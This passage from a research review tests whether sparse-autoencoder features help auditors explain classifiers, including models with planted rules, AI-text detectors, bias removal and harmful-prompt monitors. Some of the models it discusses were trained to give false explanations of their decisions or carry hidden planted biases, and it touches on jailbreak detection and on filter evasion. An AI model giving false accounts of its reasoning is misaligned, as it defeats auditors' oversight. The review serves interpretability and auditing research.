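| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

The column headings refer to how the team trained the models, and only the auditors in the last row saw an explanation. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

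The SAE features made no measurable difference in any column. The team tried four other ways of choosing which features to show, including picking the most active ones and keeping only those whose labels mentioned relevant words such as "price". All four performed about as well as the examples alone. The team also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours and $600 looking for a better auditing method. It tried 78 variants, some of which used SAE features. The method it ended up with scored one or two points above RelP and didn't use SAE features.

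Attribution helped the auditor identify the fields a rule used, which the accuracy figures don't show. In the no-explanation condition, an F1 score measured how well the fields the auditor named matched those in the rule. It was 62% with examples alone, 63% with SAE features and 78% with RelP. Much of this advantage disappeared when the auditor had to predict decisions, because it could know the right fields without knowing the right thresholds. With four-field rules, every method scored between 57% and 61%.

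Some of RelP's advantage may also come from GPT-5.1 making poor use of the examples. A simple program that generated candidate rules, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples and combined the predictions of the rest by vote scored 77.1% in the no-explanation condition and 78.5% in the false-explanation condition. It had no access to the model's internals, but its design relied on the form of the rules, which an auditor of a real filter wouldn't know.

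### What the feature labels were tracking

To see why the SAE features hadn't helped, Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to score every field in 80 of the car-buying models. For SAE features, the score depended on how many of the listed labels mentioned the field and how strongly the features with those labels activated. The researchers then considered three possible explanations for the variation in scores. The first is which field was being scored, since some fields might score highly whatever the rule. The second is the field's value, such as "used" or "new". The third is whether the rule used the field, which is what an auditor wants to know.

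For RelP, the field's identity and value explained about 5% of the variation, and whether the rule used the field explained another 56%. Whether the rule used the field explained an extra 19% for plain gradients, 2% for the most active SAE features, and 0.2% for features ranked by both rarity and activation. For that last group, the field's identity explained 33%.

In the ranking that included rarity, the car's condition appeared in the labels about 110 times on average when the rule ignored condition and 123 times when the rule used it. Colour never appeared in either case. An auditor reading the list would conclude that condition mattered and colour didn't, almost regardless of the rule. Across all ten fields, the SAE scores ranked a field that the rule used above one that it ignored about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Both attribution methods did so at least 79% of the time on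 every field.

One of the models bought a car if and only if it was used. For a used BMW, its SAE output included features labelled "describing condition", "certain model year" and "references to the BMW brand and its products". All three labels accurately described the prompt. Only the car's condition affected the decision, but the labels and activations didn't distinguish it from the other two. RelP ranked condition first, followed by price and year.

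The ranking by estimated effect failed in another way. Its top features for this car included one labelled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" and another labelled "references to legal or structured standards". These features may have influenced the answer, but their labels don't help someone work out a rule about cars. The analysis could count a feature only if its label mentioned the right field, so it shows that an auditor couldn't get the information by reading the labels. The information may still have been present in the SAE's activations.

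### Would a question have done as well?

In the true-explanation condition, RelP raised accuracy from 73.0% to 79.4%, but asking the model for its reason raised it to 81.8%. A white-box tool can appear to reveal something hidden when a question to the model would have revealed it just as well, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. They have the same concern about AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, because auditors there can question the models freely.

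They also give a formal version. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $A$ is the best accuracy that any auditor could achieve with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le A(D,V,W) - A(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

$I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has all the other information. If it reveals nothing new, the tool cannot improve the best possible accuracy. The bound is much less informative when $I$ is above zero, because it permits a gain of five percentage points at only 0.005 nats, under 1% of the information in a coin toss. A real auditor may fall well short of the best possible accuracy, so a tool could still help by presenting known information more clearly, even if it reveals nothing new.

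Questioning a model helps only if it answers honestly. When models were trained to give false explanations, asking them questions reduced accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%, and auditors were more likely than chance to include fields from the false explanation in their proposed rules. RelP still helped with these models.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, in 163 medical language models. They also found that an auditor limited to asking questions did better when a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias more often (a rank correlation of 0.79).

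Most toxicity filters and malware detectors return a score with no explanation, so the fair comparison is between named features and extra queries, such as resubmitting a post without its asterisks. Pando's auditors couldn't make extra queries because they had to work from ten random inputs. But Zhong and colleagues used behavioural testing themselves to confirm which fields each model used. They resampled each field's value 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the model's output changed more than 1% of the time. An auditor with that many queries and a known list of fields would have little need for any of the tools.

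### How far the result carries over

Pando is a harsh test of SAEs in one respect, because Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs before the planted rules existed, so the SAEs couldn't have learned features for them. Zhong and colleagues partly checked this by mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which should keep the model's activations closer to those the SAEs were trained on. This didn't reliably help. With instruction-following text in the mix, accuracy was 82.5% with SAE features and 83.0% with examples alone. An auditor with full access to a classifier could train new SAEs on it, but Zhong and colleagues didn't do this for their fine-tuned models, so the result is weaker evidence about SAEs made for the model under audit.

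The fine-tuning also damaged the models. Wang and colleagues retested 80 of those trained without explanations and found them noticeably worse at general conversation than the original Gemma. One model gave no reason when asked for one, so the no-explanation condition may underestimate what questioning a less damaged model would achieve. They retrained all 80 by a gentler method and reran nine of the auditing tools. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. They found no reliable link between recovery and improvement for SAE features.

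A single audit can be very noisy. In Pando, five runs of the RelP auditor on one model with a three-field rule produced accuracies between 47% and 87%. Pando's averages are fairly stable because they cover 240 models per condition, but someone auditing one classifier should repeat the analysis before trusting the result.

How researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily tools can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small language models the same quirks, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes. White-box tools varied widely in how well they worked across training methods, even when the models showed the quirk about equally often. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results. Pando used one training method, so its exact percentages may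 not hold for rules that a model learns in another way.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on whether Pando's artificial rules and small models explain the poor result. The researchers looked in larger models, including Gemma 3 27B, for odd behaviour that nobody had planted, and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

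They then gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Across 1,294 questions, Claude ranked an edit that mattered above one that didn't 81.4% of the time from the conversation alone, and 81.2% of the time when it could also inspect labelled SAE features. GPT-5.5 did no better with the features, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 79.3% to 74.6%. The SAEs came from a newer Gemma Scope release for Gemma 3, and nobody had fine-tuned the model afterwards, so the mismatch in Pando can't explain these results.

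Karvonen and colleagues found that the outputs of the tools they tested usually described both the cue and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other. Pando's car features have a similar limitation. In both studies, the labels mostly described what the auditor could already read in the input. Labels might add more for a malware detector, whose input files are hard to read, but neither study tested one.

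Neither study let the auditor ablate features. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out all interventions because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Their finding therefore applies to an auditor who only reads the labels. An auditor with white-box access to a filter can ablate the "formatting marks" feature while the filter processes a few hundred wrongly blocked posts, do the same with other features of similar strength, and count how many posts each ablation unblocks.

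## Can named features expose errors, shortcuts and group bias in content filters?

People use AI-text detectors to flag student essays, vet peer reviews and screen job applications, and often no one can see or contest the reasons for a decision. The detector that Dugan and colleagues rebuilt from named features is a more realistic test case than Pando's car-buying models, because it learned its cues from ordinary data and nobody planted them.

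### Rebuilding a detector from named features

Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on about 610,000 English documents to distinguish human-written from AI-written text. They then trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for four of the model's layers further on the detector's activations. Pando's SAEs had no such extra training.

The four SAEs had 16,384 features each, or 65,536 in total. To score a feature's label, a language model read the label and predicted which band of activation strength each of 50 documents fell into. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual bands. The team kept the roughly 17,000 features that scored above 0.7 and trained the final classifier on them, a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. About 42 features contributed to the decision on an average test document, few enough for an auditor to read through.

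The result is a new model, so its feature contributions explain the original detector's decisions only as far as the two models work alike.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

The table shows the share of AI-written documents that each classifier caught, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones. The familiar text came from COLING, the same dataset as the training data. The other three sets contained different mixtures of sources and language models.

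| Classifier | Familiar text | Second COLING set | Third COLING set | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural detector | 98.9% | 77.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Named features from the detector | 96.7% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Named features from the original Gemma | 81.4% | 92.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Grammar and style measurements | 36.2% | 45.3% | 33.6% | 43.6% |

The classifier built from the detector's features nearly matched the detector on familiar text. Both did much worse on unfamiliar text, with the classifier slightly behind. The best results on unfamiliar text came from SAEs trained on Gemma before it was fine-tuned to detect AI text. Dugan and colleagues suspect that Gemma had already learned directions for AI-written text from its general training, but they leave the question open. They also warn that sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv appear in both the training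 and test data, so detectors may do worse on truly new text.

Ordinary testing on new data was enough to find the detector's most serious error, the drop from 98.9% to 53.2%. Named features are more useful for working out what might cause such a failure. In the classifier built on the original Gemma, one of the strongest signs of human writing was "URL_0", a placeholder for a web link. It was probably left over from preparing the dataset, and it would be useless on text with real links. Another strong feature responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model", which anyone can delete.

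The classifier did far better than the original detector on unfamiliar text, yet an auditor who saw only this list of features might well reject it. Such a list can show that a shortcut exists, but an auditor still has to measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### Rewriting a feature out of the text

Dugan and colleagues also checked whether a feature's importance in their classifier matched the effect of removing it from the text. They took 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each of two datasets, one of general text and one of peer reviews. For up to 50 active features per document, they gave the language model Gemini a description of the feature and asked it to remove that feature while changing as little else as possible. They compared the change in score after the rewrite with the change after ablating the feature directly.

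On peer reviews, the rank correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, depending on the SAEs and on whether the team had filtered the labels. The two changes went in the same direction for at least 89% of features. On general text, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62. Many common features there respond to full stops and sentence boundaries, which a rewrite can seldom remove. In one of the peer-review classifiers, the correlation was higher for features with better labels, at 0.87 for the quarter with the highest label scores and 0.78 for the quarter with the lowest.

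The ranking of features was fairly reliable for peer reviews, but the effect sizes often weren't. In the same classifier, ablating a feature for the word "is" changed the weighted sum by 0.30 on average, while rewriting the text to remove the word changed it by 0.91. For a feature that responds to first-person pronouns, the figures were 0.05 and 0.46. Rewriting text to change one thing usually changes others, and Gemini may have added its own signs of AI writing.

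All of these scores came from the rebuilt classifier, so an auditor of the original detector would also need to test the rewritten documents on that detector. A published list of features can also help people evade a filter.

### A detector that was too good

The peer-review data paired human reviews from two machine-learning conferences with reviews written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Every classifier that Dugan and colleagues trained on these data caught at least 99.7% of the AI-written reviews while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. Even the classifier based on grammar and style did this, although it had missed more than half of the AI-written documents in general text. Because such a weak method did almost perfectly on the reviews, the data probably contain a giveaway.

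The named features suggested several, including, for GPT-4o, the double colon after a bold section header. Others from the same analysis appear below, with the number of reviews in which each feature was active.

| What the feature responds to | Pushes the decision towards | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Numbered items in parentheses, such as "(1)" | Llama | 21 | 27,425 |
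| "See" used to point the reader elsewhere | human | 42,744 | 755 |
| A closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | human | 45,779 | 30 |

The team had added section titles in the same bold format to human and AI reviews to prevent formatting shortcuts, but the punctuation cues remained.

These cues would cause different mistakes. Hardly any human reviewer triggered the feature for numbered items, so it would rarely cause a false accusation in this dataset, but it would miss any AI-written review with a different layout. The word "thorough" appeared in thousands of human reviews, and a human reviewer who likes it would look slightly more like Llama. An auditor can check both cues without access to the detector's internals by searching the reviews for them and then editing a few.

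### When a formatting cue is a fault

Researchers disagree about whether AI-text detectors should use formatting cues. Kantamneni and colleagues recommended removing all formatting features from these detectors. Dugan and colleagues argue that if language models consistently format their text in a particular way, a detector has good reason to use that fact.

Their results only partly show whether the cue carries over to other language models. They took the detector trained on Llama's reviews and tested it on reviews by models it had never seen, again allowing 5% false alarms. It caught 96% of the reviews by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 34% of those by Gemini 1.5 Pro, so at least some of what it had learned was specific to certain models. This is a fault if the detector is meant to catch any AI-written review, but not if it is meant only to identify Llama's.

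The same test shows a problem with using the rebuilt classifier to explain the original. On reviews by Claude, the version built from the detector's named features caught 43%, less than half of what the detector caught. The detector must have used information that the rebuilt version either lacked or used badly. Both models had looked perfect on the Llama reviews, so an auditor who compared them only on those would have missed the difference. Named features from the original Gemma again transferred better, catching 98% of Claude's reviews and 94% of Gemini's.

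### Labels that cover too much

A label that passes a score filter can still be broader than its feature. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", a language model will probably label the feature "the word Tom", and the label will get a perfect score because the test examples come from the same dataset.

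To see how common this was, the team asked language models to turn some labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' real activations. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad, some only slightly. The team describes the check as informal, so "half" is a rough figure. It applies best to labels about particular words or symbols, which are the easiest to turn into search patterns.

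Auditors risk overgeneralising from a feature's label. A feature labelled as responding to "thorough" might activate only in phrases like "a thorough evaluation". An auditor who reported that the detector penalises the word would then be wrong about "thorough cleaning". Testing ten sentences from outside peer review would reveal the mistake.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

A shortcut becomes a group bias when the cue is group membership or a proxy for it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing such cues. A person reads the features behind a classifier's decisions and ablates those unrelated to the task.

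The experiment used short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right using gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A simple classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, identified the occupation correctly in 61.9% of the test biographies. When "professor" was counted as "male" and "nurse" as "female", its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4%. A classifier that ignored gender would match it in 50%.

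Marks and colleagues estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's decisions and selected the 67 with the largest effects. For each one, they read texts that strongly activated it and looked at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to occupation, including features that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. Ablating these 55 features raised accuracy on occupation to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on gender to 54.0%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with those features still ablated, raised accuracy on occupation to 93.1%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

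This is some of the best evidence that people can use features to find a bias. For comparison, the team used the test set's gender labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these gave the same overall accuracy, 88.5%, as removing the features people had picked by reading. However, the lowest accuracy among the four groups was 62.9% instead of 76.0%. The researchers had built the bias into the data, though, and knew what it was. They also studied texts and effects in detail, not just a list of short labels.

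Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran the same test on two larger models. The table shows accuracy for the worst-off group.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT, features removed | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
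| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Removing the features was much less effective on the larger models until the team retrained the classifier. On Gemma 2 2B, the classifier's accuracy on gender after removal was 51.6%, almost exactly chance, yet it still got most members of one group wrong. Its overall accuracy on occupation was 72.8%. A classifier that recognised nearly everyone in one occupation and only about half of the people in the other, regardless of gender, would produce figures like these. Removing the features therefore probably removed most of the gender bias but made the classifier favour one occupation, which retraining then corrected. An auditor who tested only for gender would have missed this fault.

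The concept bottleneck, a rival method that doesn't need an SAE, gives the classifier only scores for how closely each text matches chosen concepts. It did much worse than SHIFT with retraining on Pythia-70M, the smallest model, but slightly better on Gemma 2 9B, the largest.

### Letting software choose the features

Reading dozens of features for every classifier is slow, so researchers automated the choice of features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a language model instead of a human reader to filter the candidate features. The filter made little difference to how SAEs compared, as their scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) train a probe to predict gender and ablate the features that contribute most to its predictions, which requires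 no judge.

This is quick, but it loses what made SHIFT attractive for auditing. Because nobody has to read or name a feature, the result provides no evidence about names. It also requires someone to suspect gender bias in advance and supply gender labels, which an auditor could use to measure the bias directly.

The automated test reports how much of the lost accuracy the ablation recovers:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

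In the original SHIFT experiment, ablation raised the biased classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% before retraining. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%, so ablation closed about 86% of the gap between the two classifiers, or (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9).

Automated versions have scored far lower. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) also used Pythia-70M and removed the 20 features most related to gender. Across four pairs of occupations and three ways of building the SAEs, they recovered between 0.3% and 6.6% of the lost accuracy. Recovering 6.6% in the original experiment would have raised accuracy from 61.9% to about 64%.

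The results differ partly because Marks and colleagues removed 55 features from many places in the network, while Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 from a single layer. Duplicate features may also contribute. When Gadgil and colleagues pooled eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, the score for professors and nurses was 2.1%, compared with 4.7% for one large SAE with the same total number of features. They suggest that the pooled set contained more than 20 similar gender features, so some remained after the ablation.

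Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports higher scores for a Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 17% after removing 10 features and 35% after removing 500. But Chanin advises against using this score to rate SAEs at all. With 500 features removed, the score fell as SAEs received more training, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known true directions, the score was also negatively correlated with SAE quality when many features were removed.

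A low score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE is bad, but it shows how much of a bias can survive after someone removes a short list of suspicious features. An auditor who ablates 20 "gender" features and sees almost no change in the classifier's decisions can't conclude that it ignores gender.

### Finding bias from the outside

In the occupation experiments, the researchers measured the bias with a balanced, labelled test set, and anyone able to query the classifier could have done the same. Behavioural audits of real moderation systems work this way.

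Some audits use functional tests, which check one ability at a time. HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, includes short hateful posts and harmless ones that look similar, such as a post that quotes abuse to condemn it. A high error rate on one kind of post points to a specific weakness, which auditors can find without knowing how the detector represents such posts.

Dialect is a plausible source of bias, but it is harder to test because changing a sentence's dialect often changes its tone as well. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which human moderators were stricter with people who wrote in a direct or vernacular style, and in which posts by Black and transgender users were especially likely to be taken down. A filter that learns from such decisions could treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. To test for this, an auditor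 could collect harmless posts in each dialect, have speakers of that dialect check them, and compare the filter's false positive rates.

Language bias is easier to isolate because translation keeps most of the meaning. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues ran about 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries through Perspective API. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To check whether German speakers were just ruder, the team machine-translated tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. In a sample of 10,000 German tweets, the original scored higher than its translation by a median of 0.085.

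Machine translation does not seem to have softened the insults, since Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, with a median difference of −0.006. The team also compared summaries of the same Wikipedia pages in both languages. The German ones again scored higher, although encyclopedia summaries are unlikely to be abusive in either language. Together these checks make a language bias by far the most likely explanation.

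Nogara and colleagues then calculated that, at a threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove about ten times more of the German tweets than of their English translations. An auditor can report that figure directly, but could not get it from a list of features.

The team couldn't find the cause. Certain exact scores kept recurring in German, with the ten most common making up more than 10% of the total, which suggests a technical fault. The team checked whether particular words or special characters such as umlauts were responsible, but found no evidence for either.

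Access to the model's internals might have helped here. If a feature that responded to ordinary German words also raised the score, engineers could have started by investigating that feature. But named features might not have revealed the fault. If the repeated scores came from a later step, such as the conversion of the model's raw output into a published score, the activations could have looked normal.

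### What a feature named after a group can show

A fair toxicity filter probably needs a feature like "mentions of Jewish people" to recognise antisemitic abuse, so finding one doesn't show that the filter discriminates. Likewise, in the occupation experiment, the biased classifier and the one trained on balanced data were both built on Pythia-70M, whose activations contain information about gender. They used that information differently. The biased classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the classifier trained on balanced data.

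The label adds little evidence of bias. If, say, 95% of biased filters and 90% of fair ones had such a feature, an auditor would be only 1.06 times as likely to find it in a biased filter as in a fair one. With that likelihood ratio, an auditor who had put the chance of bias at 20% would raise it to about 21%.

Failing to find a feature for a group is weak evidence that the filter treats the group fairly. The SAE may have missed the concept or merged it with another one. The filter may also respond to things associated with the group, such as names, slang or places of worship, and the features for these would have other labels. A filter can also be unfair to a group without representing it at all. For example, if its training data contained few posts in a dialect, it could make more mistakes on that dialect without having a feature for the people who speak it.

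A group feature is more informative when an auditor can link it to a measured difference in treatment. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's moderation service flagged at least 185 of 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people. Someone with access to the model could ablate the suspected feature and score those sentences again. If the number flagged fell to 20, while the filter still caught antisemitic posts and treated sentences about other groups as before, the feature would very likely be a major cause. If the number stayed near 185, the service would be just as unfair, and the auditor would have to look for the cause elsewhere, perhaps in several features that do the same job.

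## Do monitors built on named features beat simpler detectors?

Another way to test a feature's name is to use the feature as a detector. If a feature labelled "harmful intent" captures harmful intent, its activation should separate harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as a detector trained for that job. If a linear probe does clearly better on the same activations, the model holds information about harmful intent that the feature misses, and the name overstates what the feature captures. Most of the evidence comes from monitors that check language models for misuse, but some comes from a filter for personal data and two fake-speech detectors.

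### What an auditor can inspect in each

A linear probe has one weight for each neuron in the layer, and each weight means little on its own. An auditor can still run the probe over a large body of text and read the passages that score highest.

A feature-based probe first passes the activations through an SAE. The researcher picks a few features whose average activations differ most between the two classes, then trains a logistic regression on those. With 20 features, an auditor can read every label and remove any that look irrelevant. Many researchers also expected this kind of probe to generalize better to unfamiliar data, since a few meaningful features should give it fewer accidental patterns to learn. But the SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and that loss could outweigh the benefit.

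### Harmful prompts and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct comparison, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from different datasets to test the detectors on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar prompts included jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data, and harmless requests containing harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words.

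| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| Best single feature | much worse, even on the training data | worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The team had expected the opposite. The features came from Gemma Scope, whose SAEs had not been trained on real chat conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data. That closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The features therefore lacked some of the useful information, and no choice among them could have recovered it.

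Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether Gemma has no single concept of it. A reader of the post suggested that the feature may instead match Gemma's own category, which may differ slightly from the dataset's. This matters to an auditor because a mediocre detector of harmful intent could still be a good guide to what the model treats as harmful. The reader proposed checking whether the feature predicts the model's refusals, which the comparison didn't test.

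The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Its reasons included the harmful-prompt test, failed attempts elsewhere to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models, and known faults such as absorption and poor sensitivity. By December 2025, the team's leader was describing a wider move towards methods that researchers can check on concrete tasks (Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

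Marks, who led the SHIFT experiment on occupations, disputed what the comparison shows about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would have a person inspect a probe's features and remove some, as in SHIFT. This is a good defence of SAEs as a research method, but a weaker defence of the label "harmful intent", since the single best feature couldn't even fit the training data.

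### The same contest on 113 datasets

SAEs could do badly on a single task by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 two-way classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 9B and measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

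Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that wins on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers selected detectors as a practitioner would. For each dataset, they trained five ordinary kinds of detector on the raw activations, picked the best on validation data, and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with feature-based probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

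They then tested conditions that might favour features, cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. None of these changes gave the features an advantage on average. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated text, the feature-based probe often did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations.

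One of those eight tasks shows how a good label can mislead. The detector had to spot the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. Its AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The feature didn't activate on the French phrase. If a "threats" feature in a multilingual toxicity filter had the same limitation, an auditor who tested the feature only in English would miss it.

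Other labels were wrong. A feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed this feature.

When Kantamneni and colleagues limited both kinds of probe to the last token of the prompt, probes built on features beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest activation across the whole prompt raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets, but the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%.

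### Finding bad data

Named features seemed most useful when they exposed faults in the datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. In their data, only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed this before the comparison, and the fix also helped the linear probe, so the results slightly understate the features' usefulness.

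Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar cases. In a set of human and AI-written texts, a feature for full stops reached an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, a feature that responded to bad grammar kept activating on sentences labelled grammatical, many of which were actually ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the official label on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences.

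The researchers then found both problems without an SAE. They ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. A similar probe also picked out the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. The features still had some advantages. On the mislabelled sentences, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the regression was trained on the wrong labels and the SAE was not. A probe also gives only one direction, so a shortcut that is its second or third most important cue may not show up in the top-scoring text.

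Suspecting that question marks matter is harder than detecting them. Comparisons between detectors don't measure that first step, because the researchers start with a known category and labelled examples. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against relying on features to detect a known category, but much weaker evidence against using them to discover an unknown one. Claims about discovery need strong baselines too. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words worked well on the biographies in the SHIFT experiment, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

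### A filter for personal data

The best-known result in favour of features comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). It describes a deployed filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

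Rakuten didn't want to train its personal-data filter on real customer data, so it trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones, in English and Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, processed each message, and probes classified every token from the model's activations. Rakuten deployed the feature-based probes, which found a larger share of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including raw-activation probes that could combine information from several tokens.

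Goodfire offers several reasons why its results differ from the earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other tests. The SAE was relatively small for its model, with 32,768 features, and the task concerned individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama doesn't officially support. On English-only data from the training distribution, the features had no advantage. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) provides some independent support for features, finding that they beat raw activations when computing power at the time of use is limited. However, the notes to a podcast interview with two Goodfire staff, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, list personal data among the tasks on which features sometimes do worse.

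The Rakuten result has two weaknesses for an auditor. A small language model fine-tuned for the task, with no SAE, matched the feature-based probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when a partial match was enough. Rakuten also says the features were very interpretable but doesn't report the evidence. The final classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read than a weighted sum of 20 labelled terms. The deployment shows that SAE features can be good inputs to a detector, but they would have worked equally well without labels.

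Goodfire also compared its feature-based probe with prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. The probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting. This is a strong argument for reading activations, with or without an SAE.

### Two detectors of fake speech

All these tests measure whether a detector still works on new data, whereas a 2026 project tested whether findings about one model's internals also hold for another model. It compared AASIST and SSL-AASIST, two classifiers that distinguish genuine speech recordings from fakes. They share much of their design and labelled training data, but AASIST has about 300,000 parameters, while SSL-AASIST has about 318 million and a large pretrained speech model at the front. The project used probes and interventions on activations, not SAEs.

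Of nine findings, three held for both models, one held only under some conditions, three were reversed in the second model, and two did not apply to it. For example, one finding concerned which sound frequencies carry the evidence of a fake, but SSL-AASIST has no internal units that correspond to frequencies. Two models are too few to estimate how often findings transfer, but these two are similar enough that an auditor might have been tempted to examine one and assume the findings held for the other.

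On recordings from a new dataset, both models wrongly rejected most genuine speech (70% for AASIST and 58% for SSL-AASIST). Probes on the last internal layer showed that SSL-AASIST still separated genuine from fake speech almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996, while AASIST's AUC had fallen to 0.859. Moving the decision threshold removed 85% of SSL-AASIST's errors but only 23% of AASIST's. The probes showed where the information was lost without using named features.

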